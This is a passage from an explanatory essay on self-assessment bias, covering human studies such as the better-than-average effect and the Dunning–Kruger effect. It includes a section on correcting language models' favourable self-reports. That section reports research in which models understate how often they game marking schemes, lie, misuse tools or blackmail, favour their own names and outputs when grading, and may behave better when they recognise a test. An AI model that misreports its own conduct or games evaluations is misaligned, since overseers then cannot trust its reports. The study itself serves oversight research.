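| Riding a bicycle | 64.0 | 61.0 |
| Saving money | 61.5 | 62.9 |
| Telling jokes | 46.5 | 52.4 |
| Playing chess | 27.8 | 41.0 |
| Juggling | 26.5 | 32.0 |
| Programming | 24.8 | 40.7 |

In both groups, people placed themselves too high on the easy skills and too low on three of the four hard ones. On the fourth, telling jokes, neither group's average differed clearly from 50. The worse-than-average effect was smaller in the replication but still clear. The participants rated all eight skills as desirable. Across seven samples that measured both kinds of skill, Zell and colleagues found an effect size (dz) of 1.10 for easy skills and −0.52 for hard ones.

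Kruger argues that people ask themselves whether they can juggle and forget that hardly anyone else can. To test this, he also had students rate their own skill and other people's skill separately. A fair comparison should use both ratings, so a person who thinks others drive well should place herself lower. But in the replication, people's ratings of their own driving skill had a weight of .85 in predicting the percentile they gave themselves, while their ratings of other people's skill had a weight of only −.11. The other skills showed a similar imbalance.

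Comparing different skills leaves room for other explanations, since juggling and driving differ in many ways besides difficulty. Korbmacher and colleagues therefore randomly assigned another 451 people to easier or harder versions of the same eight skills. People placed themselves at the 66th percentile for driving an automatic car at home, but at the 41st for driving a manual car in a country where traffic drives on the other side of the road. They placed themselves at the 60th percentile for telling a joke to a friend and at the 41st for telling one in a comedy club.

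Difficulty is not the only influence on how people rate themselves. Participants in the replication rated saving money harder than telling jokes, yet they put themselves at the 63rd percentile for it, whether the question was about saving 3% of their income or 20%. For the other seven skills, asking about a harder version of the skill lowered the average rating, but it turned an above-average rating into a below-average one only for driving and telling jokes. People who say they are worse than average at something hard may be making the same mistake as people who say they drive better than average.

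### Knowing less about others than about oneself

Giving one's own case more weight isn't necessarily a mistake. Moore and Healy, as the first section explained, trace errors about rank to people knowing less about others than about themselves, and a sensible person can make such errors. Someone who has done well on a quiz can't tell how far she was good and how far the quiz was easy, so she should allow for both. Moore and Healy's model gives her best guess at the others' average score:

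others' average = a × (score expected beforehand) + (1 − a) × (own score)

The weight a is the variance in skill or luck between people, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance in how easy quizzes are. Suppose the two variances are equal, so that a is ½, and she expected everyone to score about 5 out of 10. If she gets 9, her best guess for the others is 7. But if the quiz was easy and everybody got 9, they will all reason the same way and conclude that they won by two points. On a hard quiz, the same reasoning leads everybody to conclude that they lost.

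The students who took Moore and Healy's 18 quizzes made errors in the predicted directions. Before each quiz, they expected, on average, to score the same as another participant (5.36). Afterwards, they overplaced themselves by 0.48 points on easy quizzes, underplaced themselves by 1.36 points on hard ones, and were off by only 0.04 on medium ones. They learned the true scores after every quiz, but the errors did not shrink over the session. The model predicts this too, because students don't know how hard each new quiz will be.

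Overweighting the self can't explain these results as easily, because the students estimated their own score and the other person's separately rather than comparing themselves with anyone directly. Moore and Healy's account also explains why women can greatly overestimate their risk of breast cancer yet believe they are at less risk than other women. They overestimate their own small risk, and they overestimate other women's risk more because they know even less about it.

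Moore and Healy acknowledge that this account doesn't explain why direct questions usually produce larger effects than indirect ones, although some researchers attribute that difference to mismatched question formats. It also doesn't explain why people place themselves above a supposedly average person whose ratings are actually their own.

### When most people can rightly think they are above the median

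Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, made the stronger objection that a majority can rate themselves above the median without anyone making any kind of mistake, so better-than-average ratings alone can't show overconfidence. The following example adapts one from Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*.

Of 150 new drivers, 50 have high skill, 50 medium and 50 low. None of them knows their own skill level, but they all know these numbers and the chance of having an accident in the first year, which is 80% for a low-skilled driver, 40% for a medium-skilled driver and zero for a high-skilled driver. The expected result after a year is:

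| Skill | Had an accident | No accident |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 50 |
| Medium | 20 | 30 |
| Low | 40 | 10 |
| All | 60 | 90 |

Of the 90 drivers who have had no accident, 50 are in the top third. Each of the 90 therefore has a 50/90, or about 56%, chance of being in the top third, and a higher chance of being in the top half. Each correctly concludes that she is probably better than the median driver, and together they make up 60% of all drivers. The 40 who are not in the top third haven't reasoned badly. They had a lucky year, and no one can yet tell them apart from the other 50.

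When people say "I'm above the median", they usually mean "I'm probably above the median", and a survey doesn't record how probable they think it is. The percentile method avoids the problem of skewed distributions but not this one, because a person who names a single percentile also leaves out how unsure she is.

Even so, there are limits on what a group can reasonably believe. If a share x of a group each think they have at least a chance q of being in the top y, the beliefs can all be reasonable only if

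q × x ≤ y

In Svenson's study, 82.5% of the Americans placed themselves in the top 30%. If each meant that this was at least as likely as not, then on average at least 41% of the group (0.5 × 0.825) should have been in the top 30%, but only 30% can be. At most 60% could reasonably have made the claim. Koppel and colleagues' data are much closer to that limit. On the original scale, about 71% placed themselves in the top 30% for safety, which is still too many, but only 61% did so for skill. The evidence that people misjudge their driving skill is therefore much weaker than "91% think they are above the median" suggests.

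### Bets and stated probabilities

Benoît and colleagues tested how sure people are of their own performance by having 129 participants, recruited through an American university's research centre, bet on how they would rank in an easy quiz of logic and maths puzzles. Participants chose three times whether a $10 prize would depend on their rank among earlier test-takers or on a random draw with known odds.

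When the alternative was a draw with a 50% chance of winning, 74% of participants chose to bet on reaching the top half. In a survey, this would have counted as overconfidence, but it is reasonable by the inequality above. When the draw offered a 60% chance, only 64% still bet on themselves, so some of the 74% had not been very sure of reaching the top half. When the draw offered a 50% chance, 52% bet on reaching the top 30%, which is also below the 60% limit for that bet.

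People who bet on their own rank placed high less often than their bets implied. If people bet on the top 30% only when they correctly judge their chance to be at least half, at least half of those who bet should get there. Only 33% did, and a group with reasonable beliefs would do that badly less than 1% of the time. Of those who turned down the 60% draw, about 55% reached the top half when at least 60% should have, but chance could explain that shortfall.

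In a second experiment, 74 students each stated their chance of finishing in the top half of an easy quiz. In a group with reasonable beliefs, these chances have to average 50%, because exactly half of the group will finish in the top half. In the driving example, the low chances of the 60 drivers who crashed balance the high chances of the accident-free drivers. The students' stated chances averaged 67%. The excess came mostly from students who had done only moderately well on a practice quiz, which resembles the Dunning–Kruger pattern discussed in a later section.

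Both experiments have weaknesses. In the first, participants may have thought that the quiz measured ability better than it did, in which case even sensible bettors would have won too rarely. That objection doesn't apply to the average in the second experiment, but overstating one's chance by 30 percentage points cost a student less than 54 cents on average, so students had little financial reason to be accurate. People may also enjoy betting on themselves more than on a draw. Since the main weakness of one experiment doesn't apply to the other, together they make a fairly strong case that people overplace themselves on easy quizzes.

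The first experiment also gave some evidence against pride as the cause of the effect. Half of the participants read that the quiz was an intelligence test and that intelligent people earn more and live longer. These participants bet on themselves no more often than the others did, and they scored worse (16.6 out of 20, against 18).

Other researchers have run tests that people with reasonable beliefs could pass. Merkle and Weber (2011), in *True overconfidence*, asked participants how likely they thought each possible rank was, and found more overplacement than rational reasoning could explain. Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2010), in *Overconfidence is a Social Signaling Bias*, reached the same conclusion from 1,016 people's judgments about two cognitive tests. But Moore and Healy's experiment, which also used a test of this kind, found no general overplacement, and neither did one by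 Clark and Friesen. Benoît and colleagues think it is still unclear how common and how large real overplacement is.

### Whether payment for accuracy removes the effect

The effect persists when overrating oneself could cost money, which suggests that people believe their ratings and aren't merely boasting. It appeared in the betting experiments just described, and Zell and colleagues cite two earlier studies with similar results. In one, people who rated themselves above average were willing to bet on outranking others in an objective test. In the other, people overrated their performance even when they were rewarded for accuracy.

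So payment doesn't remove the effect, but these results are weak evidence of how much payment reduces it, because Benoît and colleagues paid everyone small sums and had no unpaid group for comparison.

Burks and colleagues think that a wish to impress other people explains much of what remains. Their data contradicted another explanation, that people protect a flattering image of themselves. If they did, those with the highest opinion of their ability should have been the least willing to learn their results, because they had the most to lose. Participants' personality traits strongly affected how highly they ranked themselves, in a pattern that fitted the wish to impress. Burks and colleagues leave open whether this wish biases what people believe or leads them to lie deliberately.

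## Correcting a model's report for bias in its own favour

Language models, like people, tend to describe themselves too favourably. To correct a model's description of itself, a reader needs to know which way it errs and by how much, and can't learn either from the description alone.

### The same question about the model and about other assistants

The easiest check is to ask the model the same question about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' estimates of how often they themselves would do something harmful were on average 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when the models could see the exact test questions.

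The models gave lower numbers for themselves only on some questions. On exam accuracy, where a high number is flattering, they gave higher numbers for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 7 points when working from a description and 2 points when given the exact questions. On discriminatory decisions, where neither direction was flattering, they gave almost the same numbers for both. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing their results, but the shift was in the flattering direction for all six harmful behaviours.

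The table shows the error in each answer, in percentage points above or below the models' measured behaviour. The gap between the two answers does not measure either error.

| Harmful behaviour | About itself, from a description | About AI agents in general, from a description | About itself, exact questions | About AI agents in general, exact questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in to pushback | −8 | +5 | −9 | −1 |
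| Gaming a marking scheme | −2 | +31 | −21 | −16 |
| Breaking airline policy | −12 | −5 | −1 | +6 |
| Misusing tools under pressure | −42 | −35 | −29 | −19 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 | +15 | +28 |
| Blackmail and similar acts | −33 | −17 | −33 | −18 |

When models answered from a description about gaming a marking scheme, their answers about themselves were almost right on average, but their answers about AI agents in general were far too high. Someone who saw only these two answers would wrongly conclude that models greatly understate how often they game the scheme. On lying under pressure, models that saw the exact questions overstated their own lying, even though they still put it below that of AI agents in general. On tool misuse, both answers were far too low.

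The gap therefore shows only how much the word "you" moved the answer. Finding out how wrong the answer is requires measuring the model's behaviour. Where no measurement exists, the generic answer is still the better starting point. Across all nine tests, it was 7 points too low on average, while the answer about the model itself was 19 points too low. When the models saw the exact questions, the two answers were 2 and 9 points too low, respectively.

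Describing the misconduct explicitly can make the bias worse. In an earlier round of tests, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would game the marking scheme 75% of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Flash predicted 44%. When the researchers explained that the test counted how often a model picked a wrong answer to get more points, the predictions fell to 0% and 8%.

### Predicted generosity and actual generosity

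The second check compares claims with behaviour. The experiments in *Feeling "holier than thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000) tested why most people think they are more generous than their peers. People might be right about themselves and too cynical about others, or right about others and too charitable about themselves. The researchers compared people's predictions about themselves and about their peers with what people did. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) gives the figures for two of these experiments and for a study of voting.

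| Act | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for others | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating with a partner in a game that rewards betrayal | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Voting in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |

Participants predicted other people's behaviour fairly accurately but were much too optimistic about their own. Epley and Dunning trace part of this error to how participants used base rates, meaning how often people in general do something. Participants used base rates to predict what others would do, but were unwilling to use them to predict what they would do themselves.

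In a later experiment that Dunning describes, students said they were about 90% likely to help pick up a spilled jigsaw puzzle, whether they were alone or in a group of three. They expected other students' rate of helping to fall from 72% when alone to 50% in a group, but it actually fell from 50% to 23%. The students overestimated how helpful others were, but they judged the effect of the group well for everyone except themselves.

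Models show a similar pattern when they answer "I would not" about themselves but estimate how often AI agents in general would. Similar answers don't establish that the same process produces them in people and models.

### The altruism study and its scale

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared how altruistic 24 models claimed to be with how altruistically they chose. Each model rated its agreement with 15 statements about altruism from 1 to 7. It also made 17 choices between a selfish and an altruistic option, three times each, while "advising a friend". The models' claims averaged 77.5% and their choices 65.6%, a gap of 11.9 points. Eighteen of the 24 models claimed at least 5 points more altruism than they showed.

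The size of this gap depends on how Andric put the two measures on one scale. The choices are already a percentage, namely the share of altruistic options. Andric converted the ratings with a formula:

claimed altruism = (average rating − 1) ÷ 6

The average rating was 5.65, which gives 77.5%. But a rating measures how strongly a model agrees with a statement, not how often it does something. One statement is that the model sometimes recommends giving up enjoyable opportunities to do more good. A model that recommends this one time in ten could truthfully give it a 7, which the formula turns into 100%. Another is that people should often accept personal costs to help others. This is a moral opinion, and agreeing with it predicts no particular rate of behaviour.

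The percentage of altruistic choices depends just as much on the design. In one scenario, the friend has $100 and must either keep all of it or donate all of it. In a pilot study with a balanced third option, every model chose that option every time, so the final version forced models to choose between extremes they had avoided. Another scenario asks whether to swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help. Waiting counts as selfish, although it may be the better advice. Different scenarios could have doubled the gap or eliminated it.

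Comparisons between models are more reliable because all the models faced the same statements and scenarios. Grok 4 Fast claimed more altruism than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (89% against 81%) but chose the altruistic option much less often (56% against 85%). Across all 24 models, claims and choices correlated at .36, with a confidence interval from −.04 to .66. The claims may therefore be anywhere from hardly to moderately informative about which models are more altruistic.

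Epley and Dunning's experiments avoid the problem of scale, because both predicted and actual daffodil purchases can be counted. Researchers can do the same with a model by asking in how many of 100 such situations it would do something, and then putting it in those situations, as Blandfort and Pawar did.

The same approach works for ability. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models how likely they were to succeed at tasks and compared the answers with their actual success. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would pass from tasks they would fail. Some models, but not all, became less overconfident after failing within the same conversation.

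### Favour towards the model's own name

A third check is whether a model favours its own name. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* describes a task in which a model matches each word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words with one of two names, such as GPT and Gemini. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured their own names in 87% to 98% of answers on their public websites, where 50% would mean no preference.

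Through the API, GPT-4o had no instructions about its identity, and the preference disappeared (51% and 53% against two rivals). The researchers could then assign it any identity.

| What GPT-4o was told | Answers favouring GPT over Gemini |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% |
| That it was ChatGPT | 94% |
| That it was Gemini | 0.2% |

The same happened with Claude as the rival, and even with an invented model called Kingo. The preference did not fully reverse in one case, where Gemini 2.0 Flash was told it was ChatGPT but still favoured Gemini slightly (56%), which could be chance.

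These models may just have been playing the role they were given. The researchers tested this by also instructing them to be neutral and unbiased, which hardly changed the results. This is evidence against role-play, but the assigned name might have outweighed the instruction to be neutral. In another version, models with no assigned name, and so no role to play, matched "me" with pleasant words. They could have learned this association from people, who also think well of themselves.

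The preference also affected practical judgements. When models rated job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot, they favoured the option linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons. The differences were usually less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

A preference that moves to a rival's name so easily can't come from knowledge of the model's own merits. Because the preference can move, a correction measured under one set of hidden instructions may not hold under another. Someone who asks a chatbot to compare itself with a competitor can get some idea of the bias by describing both products without their names and seeing whether the verdict changes.

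### Favour towards the model's own text

Developers often use models to grade other models' answers, and sometimes their own. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 models on grading with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no requirements. For programming problems, each requirement was that the code pass a particular test, so running the code gave the right verdict. The researchers then calculated:

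self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that a judge passes ÷ average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

Dividing by the second share corrects for judges that are lenient towards all models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Eight of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1, with GPT-5 at about 20 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 1.8. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, which makes its ratio less alarming. A judge that almost never passes other models' faulty code can have a high ratio even if it makes few mistakes about its own.

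Strong models' mistakes might also be harder for any judge to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the answers by how often the judges, taken together, misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and was zero in the easiest one. But this grouping only controls for how hard an answer is for the average judge. If GPT-5 misunderstands a problem, it may write faulty code and then overlook the fault for the same reason, even if other judges notice it. That would produce a high ratio without any favouritism.

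The results were weaker elsewhere. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. On medical conversations, GPT-5 favoured its own answers by about 4 points out of 100, measured against a panel of five judges, while both Llama judges were stricter with their own answers than with others'. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) used human judges and unrelated models for comparison, and found that most of the model judges it tested favoured their own answers or those from their model family.

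Favouring one's own text is different from overrating oneself. A cook who likes salty food may prefer her own soup in a blind tasting and still think she is a poor cook. Similarly, a model may have learned that a certain style is good, write in that style, and give it high marks wherever it appears. It needn't recognise the text as its own or have any opinion of its own ability. Pombal and colleagues found that models also favour answers from related models, which fits this explanation. The finding also fits another explanation, familiarity, which *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* discusses.

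The two biases occur together when a model grades its own answers to estimate how good it is. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3's own grading gave it a win rate of 73% against other models, when its real rate was 66%. Weaker models underestimated theirs, as a later section discusses. A self-preference ratio is therefore a reason not to let a model or related models grade its claims, but it can't be used to scale down the claims themselves. A majority vote among judges from different model families reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

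### Which human explanations fit a model

People may overrate themselves because they want to think well of themselves. *A New Look at Motivated Inference* (Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman, 1995) found that people defined success in ways that suited themselves when their self-esteem was under pressure, but not otherwise. Nothing comparable is known about models. A researcher could insult a model and see whether its self-ratings rise, but a rise wouldn't show that the model had self-esteem to protect, because it could have learned the response from the many texts in its training data written by people who did.

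Limited information about others is a more promising explanation, but it has to be adapted to models. Moore and Small (2007) found that people's tendency to place themselves too high on easy tasks and too low on hard ones grew when they learned their own results and shrank when they learned other people's. People start out knowing more about themselves than about others, but the generic-subject questions showed that this isn't true of a model. Its information about other models is out of date, however, because its training text ends before its newest competitors appear. If it has its own results, it may compare them with those of older, weaker systems and place itself too high.

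But the model is also newer than most of that text, so it may underestimate its own ability too. This could be why Blandfort and Pawar's models, working from descriptions, underestimated their own exam accuracy by 8 points and that of AI agents in general by 15 points. Giving a model its competitors' current results should help, though reading those results directly would be easier.

Focus is the effect of putting the self at the centre of a comparison. It could influence a model through wording alone, even if the model has no feelings. It can't fully explain the first-person shift, though, because Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates rather than comparisons. A user who asks "Are you more careful than other assistants?" can test for focus by also asking "Are other assistants more careful than you?"

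Of the findings on human self-assessment, the one about vague traits applies most directly to models, because a model can define "helpful" or "altruistic" in a flattering way as freely as a person can. But models still described themselves too favourably when they saw the exact test questions, so vagueness can explain only part of the bias.

People also judge almost any individual more kindly than a group. Blandfort and Pawar found something similar when they asked six models how often each of the six, by name, would misuse tools. All six denied it for every model named, although they had given a range of answers about AI agents in general. For this behaviour at least, the favourable bias applied to any named model, including competitors. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, gave varied answers about the same six, so the pattern isn't universal.

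### Training the self-description itself

In post-training, developers can reward one self-description over another, whether or not either is true. This is close to adjusting a child's brain after each sentence she says about herself, which nobody does when teaching her not to boast.

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found that GPT-4, Claude 3 and other models gave more socially desirable answers to personality questions when they could detect that they were being tested. The bias was stronger in larger and newer models.

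Changing the question format can reduce this bias. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models answer questionnaires as invented characters with known personalities. On ordinary rating scales, the answers were heavily skewed towards desirable traits. When the models instead chose between two equally desirable statements, the skew was much smaller and the answers still largely matched the characters. Because the models were describing assigned characters, the experiment does not show whether this format makes their reports about their own behaviour more accurate.

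Training can also make a model too modest. If raters reward "I'm only an AI and may be wrong" regardless of how often the model is right, it will learn to say this about tasks it nearly always gets right. The clearest evidence comes from *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026), which trained models that answer questions about images to predict their own accuracy, but sometimes used another model's results as the right answers. Two models trained on a weaker model's results underestimated their own accuracy by 7.5 and 9.1 points, and one trained on a stronger model's results overestimated its accuracy by 7.6 points.

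The direction of the bias therefore depends on what the developers rewarded, and a reader shouldn't assume that every self-report is too favourable to the model. Even in Andric's study, Llama 3.1 8B scored 17 points lower on its claims than on its choices.

### Ignorance and deliberate misreporting

A model may falsely deny a behaviour because it has no information about it, or because it has the information and withholds it. Survey researchers face a similar problem when they ask people about drug use, and one of their solutions is the list experiment, in which people report only how many of the listed activities they do, so nobody has to admit to a particular one. Suppose one group sees four harmless activities and averages 2.0. If another group sees the same list plus drug use and averages 2.3, about 30% of that group use drugs.

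Blandfort and Pawar tried this on six models and four behaviours. The rates they recovered had no correlation with behaviour (.00, with a confidence interval from −.09 to .10). Offering anonymity or phrasing the question in the third person didn't stop the denials either. Slang combined with a remark that models do this all the time worked on Llama 4 Maverick, whose answers about tool misuse then correlated with its behaviour at about .47. The same wording produced denials or noise on the other models they tried.

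The effects of incentives are harder to interpret with a model than with a person. Payment for accuracy gives a boastful person a reason to say what he believes. For a model, an offer of payment or a plea for honesty is more text in the prompt. If its answer stays the same, it may have nothing more to report, or the offer may not influence its answers. If it reports more misconduct, it may only be responding to a cue that the user wants a higher number.

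To test a correction, researchers can check whether the new answers follow the model's behaviour more closely. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, prompts that pushed models into more admissions consistently made them worse at ranking situations. This suggests that the models had little knowledge to reveal, but a model that misreported under every wording would produce the same results, and the researchers conclude that their methods can't fully separate the two explanations. The tests also can't detect a model that behaves better than usual when it recognises an evaluation. Such a model's denial could be true during the test and false afterwards.

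A better experiment would start with a model that clearly has the knowledge. For example, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and those models could describe the habit. If such a model stopped describing it when given a reason to hide it, ignorance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

### Why subtracting the average bias adds no information

Suppose a chatbot says it would never break the rules in any of three situations, but it actually breaks them 5%, 15% and 40% of the time. Its answers are 20 points too low on average. Adding 20 points to each gives 20%, 20% and 20%. The average is now right, but the answers still don't show which situation is dangerous.

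The same holds when the answers vary, because adding a constant changes their mean bias but not their rank accuracy. The limits of the correction are also visible in how error divides up:

average squared error = (mean bias)² + variance of the errors

Subtracting the mean bias removes the first term and leaves the second as it was.

An average can also be the wrong correction for a particular report. Working from descriptions, Blandfort and Pawar's models understated their behaviour by an average of 19 points across the nine tests. Adding 19 points to every answer would make their answers about gaming a marking scheme, which were almost right, 17 points too high, and would leave their answers about tool misuse 23 points too low. Subtracting the average gap in Andric's study from Llama 3.1 8B's claims would move them further from its choices, from 17 points away to 29.

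Training has the same limit. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, a model learned to estimate its overall accuracy correctly on kinds of task it had not trained on only when it was trained on its own results. But its own results were not reliably better than another model's for teaching it which kinds of task were hard for it.

Averaging the model's first-person answer with its generic answer doesn't help much either. Blandfort and Pawar found that the average was hardly more accurate at ranking situations than the generic answer alone (.31 against .30 with the exact questions), even though the two answers rank situations somewhat differently and so differ in more than flattery.

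Correcting the overall level of a model's self-ratings is still worthwhile when someone needs to know how often it will fail. A company that expects a chatbot to handle 10,000 requests needs a realistic estimate of how many will go wrong, and it can get one by correcting the chatbot's own estimate for the bias measured on the same kind of request. To decide which of those requests a person should check, the company needs records of where the chatbot has failed.

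## The Dunning–Kruger effect and how much of it is a statistical artifact

A correction for average bias adjusts everyone's self-rating by the same amount. If the least able people overrate themselves most, the correction will be too small for the people whose self-reports could do the most harm. Psychologists call this greater overrating among the least able the Dunning–Kruger effect, after the two Cornell researchers who reported it in 1999. Researchers still dispute whether it shows anything about how well the least able judge themselves.

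### Four tests at Cornell

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, tested four groups of students and asked them to estimate how they ranked among their fellow students. The first group, of 65 students, rated how funny 30 jokes were, and scored well if their ratings agreed with those of professional comedians. The second group, of 45, answered 20 logic questions from a guide to the law school admission test. The third group, of 84, looked for grammatical mistakes in 20 sentences.

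In the fourth study, 140 students attempted ten puzzles about cards. One showed four cards marked A, 7, B and 4, with the rule that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. Students had to say which cards they would turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 4, but people often choose A and 7, the cards that fit the rule.

Kruger and Dunning split each group into quarters by score and compared each quarter's average estimate with its average result. The table gives percentile ranks, where 50 is average, for three of the tests.

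| Test | Bottom quarter, actual | Bottom quarter, own estimate | Top quarter, actual | Top quarter, own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
| Grammar | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 |
| Card puzzles | 13 | 53 | 90 | 79 |

The joke test gave a similar result. People in the bottom quarter ranked at the 12th percentile but placed their sense of what is funny at the 58th. Low scorers also overestimated how many answers they got right, so they hadn't just misjudged their classmates. On the card puzzles, the bottom quarter thought they had solved 5.5 out of ten but had solved 0.3.

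Kruger and Dunning's explanation is that in many fields, the skill needed to answer well is also the skill needed to see one's errors. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it without noticing. Later writers call this the dual-burden account, because a lack of skill causes both the mistake and the failure to see it. Kruger and Dunning explain the top quarter's modesty differently. Those students knew they had done well but assumed most others had too.

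Two further experiments tested the explanation. In the first, some weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning asked the top and bottom quarters to grade five other students' tests. The grades the top quarter gave correlated .66 with the real scores, and the grades the bottom quarter gave correlated .37. After seeing how the others did, the top quarter raised their estimates of their own rank, but the bottom quarter didn't lower theirs.

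In the other experiment, a random half of the students who had done the card puzzles read a short lesson on how to solve them, while the rest did an unrelated task. All of them then marked each of their answers right or wrong and estimated their results again. In the bottom quarter, the 19 students who had read the lesson cut their estimate from 5.3 right answers to 1.0, and their estimated percentile from 51 to 32. The 18 who hadn't read it raised their estimate from 5.8 right answers to 6.3.

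This is good evidence that people who learn how to solve a problem can then see their earlier mistakes. It is weaker evidence about why low scorers misjudge themselves more than high scorers do, because the lesson nearly gave everyone the answers. Top scorers who read it also became more accurate, raising their estimates of their own percentile from 78 to 87.

Kruger and Dunning also report that, in the bottom quarter, students who marked their own answers less accurately overestimated themselves more. But for these students, one measure nearly determines the other. A student who solved none of the ten puzzles but believes she solved six correctly marks four answers as wrong and overestimates her score by six. If she believes she solved eight, she correctly marks only two and overestimates her score by eight.

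### The pattern, the explanation and the popular curve

People use "Dunning–Kruger effect" for both the pattern in the table and Kruger and Dunning's explanation of it, which has made the dispute harder to follow. *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect* (McIntosh and Della Sala, 2022) accepts that the pattern is strong but denies that it supports the explanation. It also objects that *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (Dunning, 2022) switches between the two meanings.

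Kruger and Dunning's paper does not contain the popular curve that has also taken the effect's name, in which confidence soars when a person has learned a little, collapses as they learn more, and slowly recovers. They didn't follow anyone from beginner to expert. In every row of the table, the bottom quarter ranked itself lower than the top quarter ranked itself, though the gap was much smaller than the gap in their actual performance. The least competent people were therefore not the most confident, although Dawson and de Meza (2026) attribute that claim to Kruger and Dunning in *Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life*.

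Kruger and Dunning also set limits on their explanation. People need some idea of how to answer a question before they can wrongly believe they have answered it well. Most people know they can't translate Slovenian proverbs, because they have no idea how to begin. The explanation also doesn't apply where failure is obvious. A bad golfer may know a lot about golf, and he can see when his ball lands far from where he aimed.

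### How equally good judges produce the pattern

Very tall parents tend to have children who are tall, but less tall than they are. This is an example of regression to the mean. When two measures correlate imperfectly, cases that are extreme on one are on average less extreme on the other. Test scores and self-ratings also correlate imperfectly, so people with very low scores have, on average, self-ratings that are less low.

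To see how much of the pattern this can produce, put scores and self-ratings on scales with a standard deviation of 1, where 0 is the average score and a self-rating of 0 is a claim to be average. Suppose that self-ratings correlate .29 with scores, the average that Zell and Krizan found, and that everyone is equally optimistic, by 0.4 standard deviations:

self-rating = 0.4 + 0.29 × test score + random error

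The random error has the same spread at every skill level, so nobody in this example is a worse judge of themselves than anyone else. If scores follow a bell curve, the bottom quarter's average score is −1.27. Its average self-rating is therefore 0.4 − 0.29 × 1.27, or about 0.03.

| Quarter | Average score | Average self-rating | Self-rating minus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | −1.27 | 0.03 | +1.30 |
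| Second | −0.32 | 0.31 | +0.63 |
| Third | 0.32 | 0.49 | +0.17 |
| Top | 1.27 | 0.77 | −0.50 |

Students in the bottom quarter would place themselves at about the 51st percentile on average, and those in the top quarter at about the 71st. The real students' estimates were between 53 and 62 for the bottom quarter and between 68 and 79 for the top, so this simple example comes fairly close to the original results.

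Kruger and Dunning anticipated the objection. They replied that regression alone would make the top and bottom quarters equally wrong, whereas their bottom quarter was wrong by nearly four times as much. That is true of regression alone, but optimism breaks the symmetry. If r is the correlation and b is the optimism that everyone shares, then:

bottom quarter's overestimate = 1.27 × (1 − r) + b

top quarter's underestimate = 1.27 × (1 − r) − b

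Optimism adds to the error at the bottom and cancels part of the error at the top. If optimism, b, is about 0.6, the bottom quarter's error in percentiles is nearly four times the top quarter's. That value is realistic, since Zell and colleagues found an average of 0.62 in studies that asked people for their percentile. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) credits Krueger and Mueller (2002) with being the first to combine regression and optimism in this way.

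The formulas also predict that the most skilled people will misjudge themselves the most on tasks that most people think they are bad at. The dual-burden account gives no reason to expect this, so the prediction could separate the two accounts. People tend to rate themselves below average at hard skills such as juggling, which makes b negative. If b is −0.4, the top quarter underestimates itself by 1.30 and the bottom quarter overestimates itself by only 0.50.

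### The ends of the scale

Percentiles and exam grades also have a minimum and a maximum. A student at the 5th percentile can underestimate their rank by at most five points but overestimate it by up to 95. Kruger and Dunning noted that their lowest scorers could hardly have underestimated themselves.

Magnus and Peresetsky argue that such limits are enough to explain the whole pattern. They studied 665 economics students in Moscow who predicted their grade in a statistics exam after finishing the first half. Students earned a bonus point if their prediction was within three points of their real grade. In Magnus and Peresetsky's model, each prediction is the student's real grade plus random error, and any prediction outside the scale is moved back inside it. Weak students' predictions can't fall far below their real grades, so their average prediction is too high. Strong students' average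 prediction is too low because the top of the scale similarly limits how far they can overestimate.

The argument is correct, but the limits matter little unless the errors are large. In Moscow, the differences between predictions and grades had a standard deviation of about 13 points. With errors of that size, the model implies that students who will score 12 out of 100 predict about 16 on average. This version matched the weaker students' predictions fairly well but not the stronger students'. To match the whole curve almost perfectly, Magnus and Peresetsky had to assume errors of about 30 points, more than twice the actual spread.

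The limits of the rating scale alone also can't explain why students at the 12th percentile place themselves above the 50th. The explanation must include general optimism or a very weak link between self-ratings and skill, and probably includes both.

### Why random self-ratings don't settle the matter

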